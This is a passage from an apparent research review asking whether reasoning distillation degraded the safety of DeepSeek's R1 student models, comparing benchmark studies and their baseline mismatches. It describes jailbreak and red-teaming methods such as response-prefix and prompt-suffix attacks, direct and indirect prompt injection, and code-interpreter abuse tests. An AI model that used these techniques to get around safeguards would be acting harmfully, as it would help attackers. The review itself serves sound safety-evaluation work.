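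But the scores by risk area count against this explanation. On infringement of rights, the student scored 85.1% and the instruct model 51.0%, a difference of 121 questions. The student was ahead by only 114 questions over the whole test, so it did slightly worse in the other four areas combined. The instruct model also scored 86.7% on violation of values, which was also tested in Chinese, so a general weakness in Chinese should have lowered that score too. A problem specific to infringement of rights seems more likely, perhaps with the rules that extract the chosen option from a model's response.

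Whether a student scores above or below its reference model may depend more on the reference than on distillation. The five students have responsibility rates between 47% and 53%, while the instruct models range from 45% to 64%. The three students whose references score above 60% appear to have lost responsibility, and the Llama student, whose reference scores 45%, appears to have gained it. Training on the same examples could explain why the students have such similar rates.

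### What the Chinese results say about distillation

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct beats the 14B student on all four measures, so it is the safer choice for the kind of Chinese-language service the benchmark covers.

China Unicom tested none of the starting checkpoints, so these results do not show what distillation did to the five students. Distillation raised the 14B student's harm rate only if its base checkpoint, Qwen2.5-14B, would have given fewer than six risky answers to the same 463 questions. A model with no safety tuning would probably not do so well unless much of its output was incoherent. Distillation lowered the responsibility rate only if the base checkpoint would have refused with guidance more than half the time. On both measures, distillation more likely made the 14B student safer.

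Accuracy on discrimination is harder to judge. All five students scored 2 to 25 points below their references. The matched 70B pair also shows a drop, so distillation can cause one. But the base checkpoints might have scored as low as the students before distillation.

China Unicom also fine-tuned the students on about 50,000 examples, which combined safety instructions with step-by-step reasoning. The six students' average responsibility rate rose from 50.7% to 65.9%, above the instruct models' 55.6%, and their average harm rate halved to 1.6%. The paper presents this training as a way to restore safety lost in distillation, but for five of the students it was probably the first dedicated safety tuning.

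### A 60-point difference in English

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) find a much larger difference in English-language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, they ask whether turning an instruct model into a reasoning model preserves its safety and other desirable behaviour. They compare each reasoning model with a "matched" instruct baseline. This baseline is an instruct model of the same family and size, but it may not be the checkpoint from which the reasoning model was trained.

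| Reasoning model | Instruct baseline | Kind of pair | Type included in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen-1.5B student | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | mismatched | yes |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | mismatched | yes |
| DeepSeek's Llama-8B student | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | mismatched | yes |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-14B student | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | mismatched | yes |
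| s1.1 (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct, same size | probably matched | no |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, DeepCoder (1.5B, 14B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct, same size | probably mismatched | no |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | mismatched | no |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | unclear | no |

The s1.1 models were probably compared with the models they were trained from, because the 32B version started from an instruct checkpoint. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder appear to be DeepSeek students with further reinforcement learning. In a test of toxic language under three kinds of prompt, DeepScaleR scored 23.6, 36.2 and 18.5, close to the 23.3, 36.4 and 18.0 of DeepSeek's 1.5B student. Qwen3-4B cannot have been trained from the model it was compared with, because Qwen released that model later.

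DeepSeek's two smallest students started from math-specialised checkpoints, but Kini and colleagues compared them with general instruct models, so these baselines also differ in specialisation. China Unicom compared the same two students with math-specialised instruct models. Across the two studies, each student therefore has two different "before" scores, neither from its starting checkpoint.

The safety test used prompts from HADES, a set of harmful requests about subjects such as violence, financial fraud and self-harm. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, not the reasoning. The safety score, the share of attacks that failed, was 80% for the instruct models and 20% for the distilled ones. The paper gives no figures for individual models, but the test covered only instruct models and DeepSeek's students, so no student could be compared with an instruct model it was trained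 from. The s1.1 models, which probably did start from their instruct baselines, were not in this test.

The students have an unsafe rate of 80% and the instruct models 20%, a reported safety loss of 60 points. Distillation made the students less safe than their starting checkpoints only if those checkpoints had an average unsafe rate below 80% on the same prompts. This is plausible, since the base checkpoints discussed earlier had unsafe rates between 39% and 73%, though on other tests. The HADES result is therefore more likely than China Unicom's to include some real damage from distillation, but measuring that damage would require testing the base checkpoints.

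### The reference model can reverse the result

Kini and colleagues do report toxicity results for each model, and these show how much the comparison depends on the baseline. Each model continued about 1,200 text fragments, and an automatic service called Perspective rated how toxic the continuations were. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, when the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) encouraged toxic language.

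| Student | Instruct baseline | Student's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 27.5 | 36.4 | +8.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 57.4 | 46.4 | −11.1 |
| Llama-8B | 8.1 | 50.1 | +42.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 57.7 | 47.7 | −10.0 |

The three larger students score within four points of one another, while their baselines range from 8 to 58. Distillation appears to have badly harmed the Llama student because its baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, resists these prompts unusually well. The 14B student is almost as toxic but appears improved because its baseline is worse. The Llama student may never have had its baseline's resistance, since Meta could have added it during instruction tuning, which DeepSeek's starting checkpoint had not received.

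The same problem affects the paper's explanation of its results. Kini and colleagues attribute the changes to "behavioral drift", which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that two models give to the first model's responses. It is zero when the models behave identically. DeepSeek's 1.5B student has a divergence of 12.3 from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions about recent news and 357 on the toxicity prompts. But the student did not drift from that instruct model, because it was not trained from it. The divergence also reflects the math pretraining that only the student's base model received and the instruction tuning that only the instruct model received.

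### Testing the students without an instruct reference

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, avoid most of these problems. They list the correct starting checkpoint for every DeepSeek student, and their only comparison with an instruct model is the matched 70B pair. For the other five students, they report absolute safety scores and conclude that reasoning models need better safety training, which does not depend on how safe the students were before distillation.

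The main tests used 310 harmful requests from the StrongReject set and 250 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Llama Guard classified the responses. In an earlier trial on 272 responses, its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. On StrongReject, the five students' share of safe responses ranged from 19.2% for the 1.5B model to 50.5% for the 32B model.

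The study's table also lists reasoning models that started from instruct checkpoints, including Sky-T1 and QwQ, which both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Sky-T1 was safe on 51.4% of the StrongReject requests, about the same as DeepSeek's 32B student, while QwQ was safe on 97.1%. Starting from an instruct checkpoint therefore did not guarantee a safer reasoning model. The three models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint.

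The safety score also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning, the final answer, or both. When Jiang and colleagues rated the two parts separately, 41.1% of the R1 series' StrongReject responses were safe in both, and another 22.4% had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. An instruct model usually writes no separate reasoning for a judge to mark unsafe, so comparing a student's whole response with an instruct model's answer would add another mismatch.

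Jiang and colleagues also made the students skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. The five students' safe rates on StrongReject then rose to between 95.2% and 99.7%. Part of the rise could be because the judge had no reasoning to mark as unsafe, but the answers must have changed too, since only about 64% of the series' answers were safe with normal reasoning. Llama Guard also marks harmless replies as safe even if they are not refusals. Even so, the result suggests that these students can avoid giving harmful answers despite having no documented safety tuning. They could have learned to do this from pretraining text or from DeepSeek's distillation examples.

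## The R1 students compared with their actual starting checkpoints

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, report Huawei's comparison of 32 open models, which included three of DeepSeek's students and the exact checkpoints DeepSeek trained them from. They conclude that reasoning distillation causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". But they also report that, in the three matched pairs, one student became safer under one type of attack and the other two barely changed.

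Li and colleagues used about 22,000 test prompts from five public sets. They sent each prompt as written, and again with added text that pushed the model to comply. A prompt suffix attack put this text at the end of the user's message, while a response prefix attack put it at the start of the model's response, so that the model seemed to have agreed already. Each attack had a weaker and a stronger version. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged every response nine times, and the study used the majority verdict. A reasoning model's response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe.

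### The reference checkpoints

An appendix lists five R1 students and six reference models. One of the six, Qwen2.5-7B, was probably listed by mistake, because Li and colleagues discuss only the other five, and their total of 32 models is correct only if Qwen2.5-7B is not a separate entry. They describe Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B as "non-instruct" models, so both were base checkpoints.

| Student | Huawei's reference | Starting checkpoint | Kind of pair | Effect Huawei describes |
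|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | matched | negligible improvement |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | matched | negligible improvement |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | matched | safer under prompt suffix attacks |
| 0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B Base | mismatched | safer under prompt suffix attacks |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | mismatched | much less safe under prompt suffix attacks |

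### Does distillation systematically degrade safety?

In Finding 7, their conclusion about distillation, Li and colleagues write that safety generally gets worse whether or not the student reasons before answering. But they also write that distillation protected the 32B model against prompt suffix attacks in both modes. The only large loss they describe is in the 70B student, which started from an instruct checkpoint. In the abstract, they write more cautiously that distillation "may lead to" degradation.

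The evidence for a general loss of safety comes mainly from response prefix attacks. Li and colleagues write that distilled reasoning appears to go with higher unsafe rates under the stronger version of this attack. They also write that DeepSeek's students "consistently underperform their base models" when discussing their overall ranking, which uses each model's worst result on each dataset across all the attacks. Averaged over the 32 models, response prefix attacks raised unsafe rates by 35 to 41 points and prompt suffix attacks by only 3 to 5, so the ranking mostly reflects response prefix attacks. A student could therefore rank below its starting checkpoint even if it handled ordinary requests better.

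The scoring rule also biases the comparison against the students, because it counts unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers, and a base checkpoint usually writes no separate reasoning. Under the stronger response prefix attack on SORRY-Bench, DeepSeek's Qwen3 student gave unsafe answers 22.5% of the time, and counting unsafe reasoning as well raised the figure to 37.3%. If the other students behave similarly, a student whose answers were as safe as its base checkpoint's would look about 15 percentage points worse.

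Some of that reasoning may also have been harmless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is slightly too quick to flag reasoning that merely discusses harm. In their example, a model refused to help spread fake news, and the classifier labeled its response safe only about 80% of the time. Nine votes would almost always correct an error that rare, but they would not help when the classifier misjudges a piece of reasoning more often than not.

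Greater ability could explain another part of the increase. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation makes a model better at interpreting and following a prompt. When a response already begins by agreeing to help, a capable student may continue with usable instructions, while its base checkpoint produces text too vague to count as harmful. The student would then be more dangerous, but not because it had lost any refusals.

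The base checkpoints' scores are also uncertain. The study reports only Qwen's chat template for Qwen2.5. That template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy in the mathematics tests described earlier and may also have affected its safety score. Li and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings, which may differ between a student and its starting checkpoint.

The three matched pairs therefore don't support a systematic loss of safety. They suggest a gain for the 32B model under prompt suffix attacks, little change for the 7B and 14B models, and perhaps some loss under response prefix attacks.

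### The Qwen3 student and its sibling

DeepSeek made its 0528 student from Qwen3 8B Base, although Li and colleagues treat the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B as its starting point. Qwen built Qwen3-8B from the same base checkpoint, so comparing it with the student shows whether DeepSeek's or Qwen's training produced the safer model.

Li and colleagues give exact unsafe rates for this pair on SORRY-Bench's 9,236 prompts, using the stronger version of each attack with reasoning turned on.

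| Attack | Part judged | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt suffix | Reasoning | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Prompt suffix | Answer | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Prompt suffix | Either unsafe | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Response prefix | Reasoning | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| Response prefix | Answer | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Response prefix | Either unsafe | 36.5% | 37.3% |

The student was 7 points safer under the prompt suffix attack. Under the response prefix attack, the overall totals differed by only about 70 prompts, though the student's answers were unsafe 4.7 points more often. Both models write reasoning, so the scoring rule doesn't put the student at the same disadvantage here.

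Li and colleagues present the first result as a benefit of distillation, which it probably is, but the table doesn't measure that benefit. Qwen's training very likely made Qwen3-8B safer than Qwen3 8B Base, the student's actual starting checkpoint. If so, the student improved on that checkpoint by more than 7 points under the prompt suffix attack. Under the response prefix attack, the student could also be safer than Qwen3 8B Base despite doing slightly worse than Qwen3-8B. Testing Qwen3 8B Base on the same prompts would settle both points.

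### How often base checkpoints refuse

Distillation can only remove refusals that the starting checkpoint already makes. Several measurements have found that base models refuse some harmful requests. These findings contradict researchers' earlier assumption, stated in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), that "base models do not refuse harmful requests".

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base checkpoints (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful requests. On average they refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. The base checkpoints refused only 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary. The test identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed some.

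Two studies cover models closer to DeepSeek's students. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals by three base checkpoints on harmful requests from BeaverTails. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports refusal rates for Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the exact checkpoints from which DeepSeek trained two of its students. That test detected refusals by keyword and used an attack that writes the opening of the model's response.

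| Base checkpoint | Test | Base refusal rate | Instruct refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | pre-written opening | 48% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pre-written opening | 40% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35% | not given |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48% | not given |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | BeaverTails | 16% | not given |

In the first two rows, the checkpoint gap is 39 points for the 14B student and 47 points for the 32B student. Even if distillation had changed nothing, comparing the students with the instruct versions would have shown losses of that size on this test.

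The table also shows that base checkpoints already have some ability to refuse, which a student could lose. A student that started from Qwen2.5-14B and refused 20% of the requests on this test would be less safe than its starting checkpoint. "Never instilled" is therefore accurate for deliberate safety tuning, but not for all refusal behavior.

Refusal rates for the other starting checkpoints are harder to find. The nearest match for the Llama 8B student is Llama-3-8B, from the release before Llama 3.1. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) studies the refusal mechanism of Llama-3.1-8B itself and cites earlier evidence that base models refuse some harmful instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was built on the general model Qwen2.5-7B, but the extra pretraining on mathematics could have changed how often the math model refuses.

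### Why base checkpoints refuse

Many of these refusals probably come from pretraining text. Web pages written since ChatGPT's release contain conversations in which a chatbot declines to help. Some developers also deliberately add instructions and responses to the pretraining data. Commenters on the LessWrong post quote Qwen's report on Qwen2, which describes mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, along with text written by earlier Qwen models. If Qwen continued this practice for Qwen2.5, the base checkpoints' training data already included a good deal of assistant-like behaviour.

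Chatbot text can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT and the model still refused about half the requests. Its refusals differed in being short and blunt, and some were what the post calls "incompetent refusals", where the model claims not to understand the request or not to know how to help. Training on capable reasoning could easily remove these refusals. Counting refusals would then make the model seem less safe, even though harm was never its reason for declining these requests.

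Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. One commenter tested Pythia 12B, an older model with well-documented pretraining data, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. When the commenter added a sentence describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though often incompetently. Almost any student could therefore look safer or less safe than its base checkpoint, depending on the prompt used. The Qwen checkpoints may be steadier. Qwen 1.5's base version worked well with Qwen's chat template, whereas Gemma's base version mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template.

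### Students and base checkpoints on separate tests

Two base checkpoints had lower unsafe rates than DeepSeek's five base-started students, but the rates come from separate studies that used different tests. Yu and colleagues found unsafe rates of 33% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for Llama-3-8B on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues' StrongReject results for the five students correspond to unsafe rates of about 50% to 81%. If the two tests were equally hard, distillation would have made most of these students less safe.

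But Jiang and colleagues counted unsafe reasoning in those figures. When they judged only the final answers, about 36% were unsafe across the R1 series, which is within the range of the two base checkpoints. That average includes models other than the five students, and the two studies used different requests and judges. Even so, the apparent loss of safety seems to depend largely on whether unsafe reasoning is counted along with unsafe answers.

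The Llama 8B student looked much safer in an early test. *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning can remove safeguards, tested the student before any further training, and only two harmful requests succeeded. The student often cited laws and possible safety measures in its reasoning. Even when it refused, its reasoning sometimes revealed harmful material, which a stricter judge would have marked as unsafe. If Llama-3.1-8B refuses about half of harmful requests, as its predecessor did, distillation probably made the model's final answers safer, at least on plain requests like these.

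### What the distillation data could teach

DeepSeek trained the students only on its 804,745 examples, so any new refusals had to come from those examples. About three-quarters of them are mathematics and code problems. DeepSeek kept a reasoning example only if the teacher's answer was correct, so in practice these examples show a model trying to solve whatever it receives. They contain little that would teach a student to decline, and they might teach it to attempt every request.

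The 177,812 general examples are the more likely source of refusals. They make up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its text, because they average 1,420 tokens each, while the mathematics examples average 6,094. The 6% share probably understates their importance for safety, because a refusal takes few tokens and a student might learn to refuse from a few thousand examples.

Some of the general examples are about code, since *DeepSeek-R1* counts program repair and web design among them, along with translation and questions about the model itself. The examples that DeepSeek reused from fine-tuning its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, may well include refusals, but the paper does not mention any. DeepSeek also had 12,000 questions for assessing harmlessness, but it describes them as part of the data for reinforcement learning, which the students did not go through.

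DeepSeek also says it wanted the model's reasoning in the general examples to begin by working out the user's full situation, including unstated needs. Human annotators checked the results. These instructions are aimed at helpfulness, and the published principles do not include considering whether a request could cause harm.

DeepSeek asked V3 to write reasoning before the answer for some general examples, but included no reasoning for simple messages such as "hello". This could help explain why Jiang and colleagues got far safer responses when they made the students skip their reasoning. An empty reasoning section resembles the examples that came most directly from V3's chat data. If that data included refusals, the students may have learned to refuse mainly in that format. The refusals could also come from pretraining, in which case the base checkpoints should show them too.

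If the data taught little about refusing, a student's unsafe answers should still resemble those of its starting checkpoint. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found this pattern in a different group of students. They trained smaller instruct models on reasoning about safety written by several of DeepSeek's distilled models, and compared the probabilities that each student and its starting model gave to each response's tokens. The two agreed more closely on unsafe responses than on safe ones, which suggests that much of the unsafe behaviour was left over from the starting model.

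Pathmanathan and Huang also had each student write eight responses to every request and selected the one whose internal representation was least similar to the starting model's. This reduced the unsafe rate by 28% to 35% on three tests, averaged across the models. The result fits the small changes Huawei reports for the 7B and 14B students, but it is only indirect evidence about those students, because Pathmanathan and Huang started from instruct checkpoints and trained a small set of added weights on data written specifically for safety.

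### A second student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B

OpenR1-Distill-7B could help show what the general examples contributed. It comes from the same base model as DeepSeek's 7B student and has similar abilities, but its training data had no general examples. Open R1's model card gives no safety scores, and there seems to be no published safety test of the model.

Such a test would need only the two students and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all of which anyone can download. If DeepSeek's student refused many more harmful requests than Open R1's, the general examples would be the most likely reason. If both refused about as often as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distillation probably added little in either case. Running both students with an empty reasoning section would also test whether the refusals in that format came from V3's data.

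The comparison would be imperfect because the two students were trained differently. Open R1 trained for five epochs and DeepSeek for two or three, and DeepSeek's initial learning rate was twice as high. Open R1 also used the released DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher, whereas DeepSeek may have sampled its reasoning examples before the teacher's safety training. If Open R1's student were safer, the teacher's safety training could be the reason.

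## Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before and after distillation from R1

DeepSeek's 70B student is the only one of the original six that started from a safety-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Comparing the two therefore measures how distillation changed that model's safety. In the earlier notation, this difference is U(S′) − U(I), which excludes the checkpoint gap.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the widest range of English tests on the pair in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, and Jiang and colleagues also tested the pair in English. China Unicom's *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* tested it in Chinese. Li and colleagues at Huawei compared the distilled model with an older Llama model. All figures in the table are percentages.

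| Study | Test | Measure | Instruct | Student | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AIR-Bench | safe answers | 52.9 | 46.0 | instruct |
| Zhou and colleagues | cyberattack requests | safe answers | 27.1 | 22.3 | instruct |
| Zhou and colleagues | code interpreter abuse | safe answers | 70.4 | 43.2 | instruct |
| Zhou and colleagues | spear phishing | safe conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | instruct |
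| Zhou and colleagues | prompt injection | successful attacks | 25.09 | 39.04 | instruct |
| Zhou and colleagues | WildGuard jailbreaks | successful attacks | 82.11 | 74.56 | student |
| Zhou and colleagues | XSTest (harmless requests) | full or partial refusals | 3.2 | 5.2 | n/a |
| Zhao and colleagues | StrongReject | refusals | 95.63 | 89.17 | instruct |
| Zhao and colleagues | WildJailbreak | refusals | 19.50 | 28.25 | student |
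| Jiang and colleagues | head-to-head comparison | wins | 45.7 | 32.3 | instruct |
| China Unicom | Chinese multiple choice | accuracy | 87.43 | 82.58 | instruct |
| China Unicom | Chinese risky questions | refusal rate | 52.48 | 55.08 | student |
| China Unicom | Chinese risky questions | responsibility rate | 50.32 | 53.78 | student |
| China Unicom | Chinese risky questions | harm rate | 6.91 | 3.46 | student |
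| Li and colleagues | AdvBench with prompt suffix attack | unsafe responses | 7.9 (Llama 3.1) | 58.6 | instruct |

### Losses on most of the English tests

Zhou and colleagues call the reference model only "Llama 3.3-70b", but it is almost certainly the instruct model, because Llama 3.3 has no base checkpoint. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on Llama-3.1-70B, as Jiang and colleagues note. Zhou and colleagues' other before-and-after pair, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, is mismatched because R1 started from V3-Base.

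The largest test, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 requests covering 314 risk categories from government regulations and company policies. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each final answer and counted it as safe if nothing in it would help with the harmful request. The student gave about 390 fewer safe answers than Llama, too large a difference to be chance variation between prompts. Llama was more than 20 points safer in categories such as security risks and operational misuse, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

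Zhou and colleagues used four more tests from the cybersecurity suite CyberSecEval. The biggest loss, 27 points, came on 500 prompts that try to get a model to misuse a code interpreter, which runs the code the model writes. The share of malicious responses rose from 24% to 68% for post-exploitation (what an intruder does after breaking in) and from 41% to 77% for social engineering. The share barely changed for attempts to escape the container that isolates the code.

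The cyberattack and phishing results are weaker evidence. On 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, the student gave about 18 fewer safe answers, which could be chance. In the phishing test, the tested model plays an attacker who tries to trick a second model into revealing information or running malware. A conversation counts as safe only if the tested model never attempts the attack. Llama had almost no safety to lose in this test, because only 8 of its 200 conversations were safe, compared with none of the student's.

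Prompt injection inserts instructions that override the model's intended task. The student's higher failure rate came entirely from direct injections, which succeeded 33.7% of the time against the student and 15.8% against Llama. Indirect injections, which reach the model through other material it reads, succeeded 58.2% of the time against both.

On 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, the student fully or partly refused 13 and Llama 8. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the student became less cautious in general.

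Zhou and colleagues also measured how much an unsafe answer would help someone with bad intentions. They took AIR-Bench requests that both models had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which rate qualities such as helpfulness. The student's answers scored higher. The student also scored higher on phishing skill, averaging 1.96 out of 5 to Llama's 1.61. The grader was Llama 3.3 itself, so a bias towards its own writing would have narrowed this difference. The greater harmfulness of the student's answers probably reflects greater ability, and a count of refusals would not detect it.

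The paper's jailbreak results contradict its conclusion that distillation made the model less safe in every safety test. On 810 jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often against the distilled model than against Llama.

### Why the student did better against jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues also found that the student refused fewer of the plain harmful requests in StrongReject but more of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. They too used GPT-4o as the judge.

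The starting scores may explain part of this. Llama refused about 96% of the StrongReject requests but fewer than 20% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so the distilled model had much more room to improve on WildJailbreak. Reasoning might also help a model recognize a disguised harmful request. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which reasoning models identified a hazard while thinking and then answered fairly safely. In other cases, the model identified the hazard but complied anyway, treated the disguised request as harmless, or never considered safety.

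An experiment by Zhao and colleagues makes it unlikely that reasoning produced the gain. When they forced the student to answer without reasoning, its refusal rate rose to 99.17% on StrongReject and 89.10% on WildJailbreak, both higher than Llama's. If reasoning protected the student from jailbreaks, removing it should have made the student less safe.

The result also shows that distillation left the student able to refuse. But skipping the reasoning cut the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 71.57 to 41.17. Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the student refused harmless requests when it skipped the reasoning, so some of the extra refusals may have been indiscriminate.

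They also found that the student reasoned for longer on requests where it did worse than Llama. On StrongReject, its reasoning averaged 781 tokens on these requests and 505 on those where it did better. They suggest that overlong reasoning may do harm. But the longer reasoning could equally be a result of complying, because planning a full answer takes more text than deciding to refuse.

### When the reasoning counts

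Zhou and colleagues used the same judge and instructions to score the distilled model's reasoning and answers separately. The table shows the percentage of each judged safe, with the original Llama's answers for comparison.

| Test | Llama's answers | Student's answers | Student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9 | 46.0 | 40.4 |
| Cyberattack requests | 27.1 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Code interpreter abuse | 70.4 | 43.2 | 35.0 |
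| WildGuard jailbreaks | 17.9 | 28.7 | 15.3 |

The losses on the first three tests appear in the answers alone, so a stricter rule for reasoning did not create them. On jailbreaks, the student's answers were safer than Llama's, but its reasoning was slightly less safe. (The 28.7% is about three points higher than the main jailbreak result implies, and the paper does not explain the difference. The student's answers are safer than Llama's on either figure.)

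Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer took two main forms. In one, the model worked out how to carry out the harmful request and refused only at the end, so anyone reading the reasoning already had the information. In the other, it noticed the risk early and mentioned some relevant but general facts while looking for a harmless way to help. The second form is much less dangerous, but a judge can mark both as unsafe.

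In Zhao and colleagues' WildJailbreak results, Llama scored 19.50%. The student's answer was safe 28.25% of the time, but its reasoning and answer were both safe only 11.20% of the time. Distillation therefore improved resistance to jailbreaks by about 9 points if only the answer counts, but reduced it by about 8 if the reasoning must be safe too. The answer-only figure suits a service that hides the reasoning from users, and the stricter figure suits one that displays it.

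The choice of judge also affects the results. Jiang and colleagues gave the whole response, including the reasoning, to Llama Guard and found only 55.3% of the student's StrongReject responses safe. Zhao and colleagues counted 89.17% as refusals, using GPT-4o with instructions to count a response as a refusal if it offered no specific help.

Jiang and colleagues compared the two models on prompts from StrongReject and WildJailbreak. They used Llama Guard's flags to narrow the responses to 350 pairs, then asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was safer. GPT-4o chose Llama's response in 160 pairs, the student's in 113, and neither in the other 77. Because the pairs were selected this way, these figures are not rates for the full set of prompts, but a lead that large is unlikely to be chance.

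The student also beat Llama-3.1-70B, the base checkpoint for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 76.6% of prompts. This puts the student between the base and instruct models in safety, so distillation may have removed only part of the safety that Meta's tuning added. Some of the student's lead could come from the base checkpoint writing incoherent text, which is a problem for any comparison with a base model.

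### Mixed results in Chinese

In China Unicom's test, the student gave 16 risky answers to 463 questions, half as many as Llama. Nearly all of the improvement came on questions about violation of values, where risky answers fell from 27 to 12. The refusal rate rose from 72.2% to 81.2% on those questions but fell from 25.9% to 19.8% on discrimination. The student refused about 24 more questions on violation of values and 12 fewer on discrimination, a net gain of 12 that could be chance.

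The multiple-choice scores also fell mainly because of the questions on discrimination. The student answered 76 fewer of the 1,567 questions correctly overall, and 66 fewer on discrimination. Its accuracy on questions about requirements for sensitive services rose from 71.7% to 88.9%.

China Unicom attributes the improvement to the Chinese text in the distillation data, as it did for the 8B student. The explanation is more plausible here because the student is compared with its actual starting checkpoint. But better Chinese should also have helped with discrimination, where the student got worse on both tasks.

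The student may instead have learned R1's patterns of response to subjects that Chinese regulation treats as sensitive. R1 seems to have such patterns. For example, when Zhou and colleagues asked it why purple carrots should not get US visas, it replied with a statement about China's commitment to equality. If DeepSeek's general examples contained similar responses, they could have raised refusals on violation of values without making the student safer on cybercrime, where the English tests found the largest losses. China Unicom does not name its judge or specify which part of the response the judge read, so differences in scoring could also contribute.

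### Huawei's result used Llama 3.1

Li and colleagues report the largest loss of safety. Under a prompt suffix attack, the unsafe rate on AdvBench rose from 7.9% for the reference model to 58.6% for the distilled student. They name the reference as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and this is very probably the model they ran. Their list of models includes it twice, once among the ordinary instruct models and once as the student's supposed base, and includes no Llama 3.3 model apart from the student.

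Meta built both instruct models on the same 70B base checkpoint but tuned them separately. The reported increase of 50.7 points therefore combines the effect of distillation with any difference in safety between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. If distillation had no effect, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would have an unsafe rate of 58.6% on the same prompts. That seems unlikely, because the model refused nearly all the plain requests in Zhao and colleagues' test, and suffix attacks added only 3 to 5 points on average across Huawei's models. A high rate is still possible, because the model did poorly against other jailbreaks. Distillation probably caused most of the increase, but the size of its effect is uncertain until someone tests Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the same prompts.

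Huawei's result favours Llama, unlike the two jailbreak tests that favoured the student, partly because Li and colleagues also count unsafe reasoning. They give no separate figure for the 70B student's answers. The type of attack may also matter. The added text imitates the start of a reasoning model's thoughts, and DeepSeek had trained the student on hundreds of thousands of examples that begin with such thoughts. The student may have continued the text as if it were its own reasoning, while Llama may have treated it as an odd part of the user's message.

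### How far one pair can be generalised

These results are good evidence that distillation can weaken a safety-tuned model. The AIR-Bench, code interpreter and StrongReject losses all come from a matched pair of models, and at least the first two do not depend on scoring the reasoning. The size of the loss is specific to one training run on DeepSeek's mixture of data. A mixture with more refusals might have preserved more of Llama's safety.

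DeepSeek also used its lowest initial learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for this student. A lower rate makes smaller changes to the weights at each step, so an instruct model trained at the higher rates used for the smaller students might have lost more of its safety. But developers usually choose lower rates for larger models, and nobody has tested DeepSeek's recipe on the 70B model at a higher rate.

Comparing the two models also doesn't show that training on reasoning caused the loss of safety. Supervised fine-tuning in general could have caused it, and Zhou and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier findings about such fine-tuning. Separating the two explanations would require a control model trained on the same data with the reasoning removed, which nobody outside DeepSeek can make without that data.

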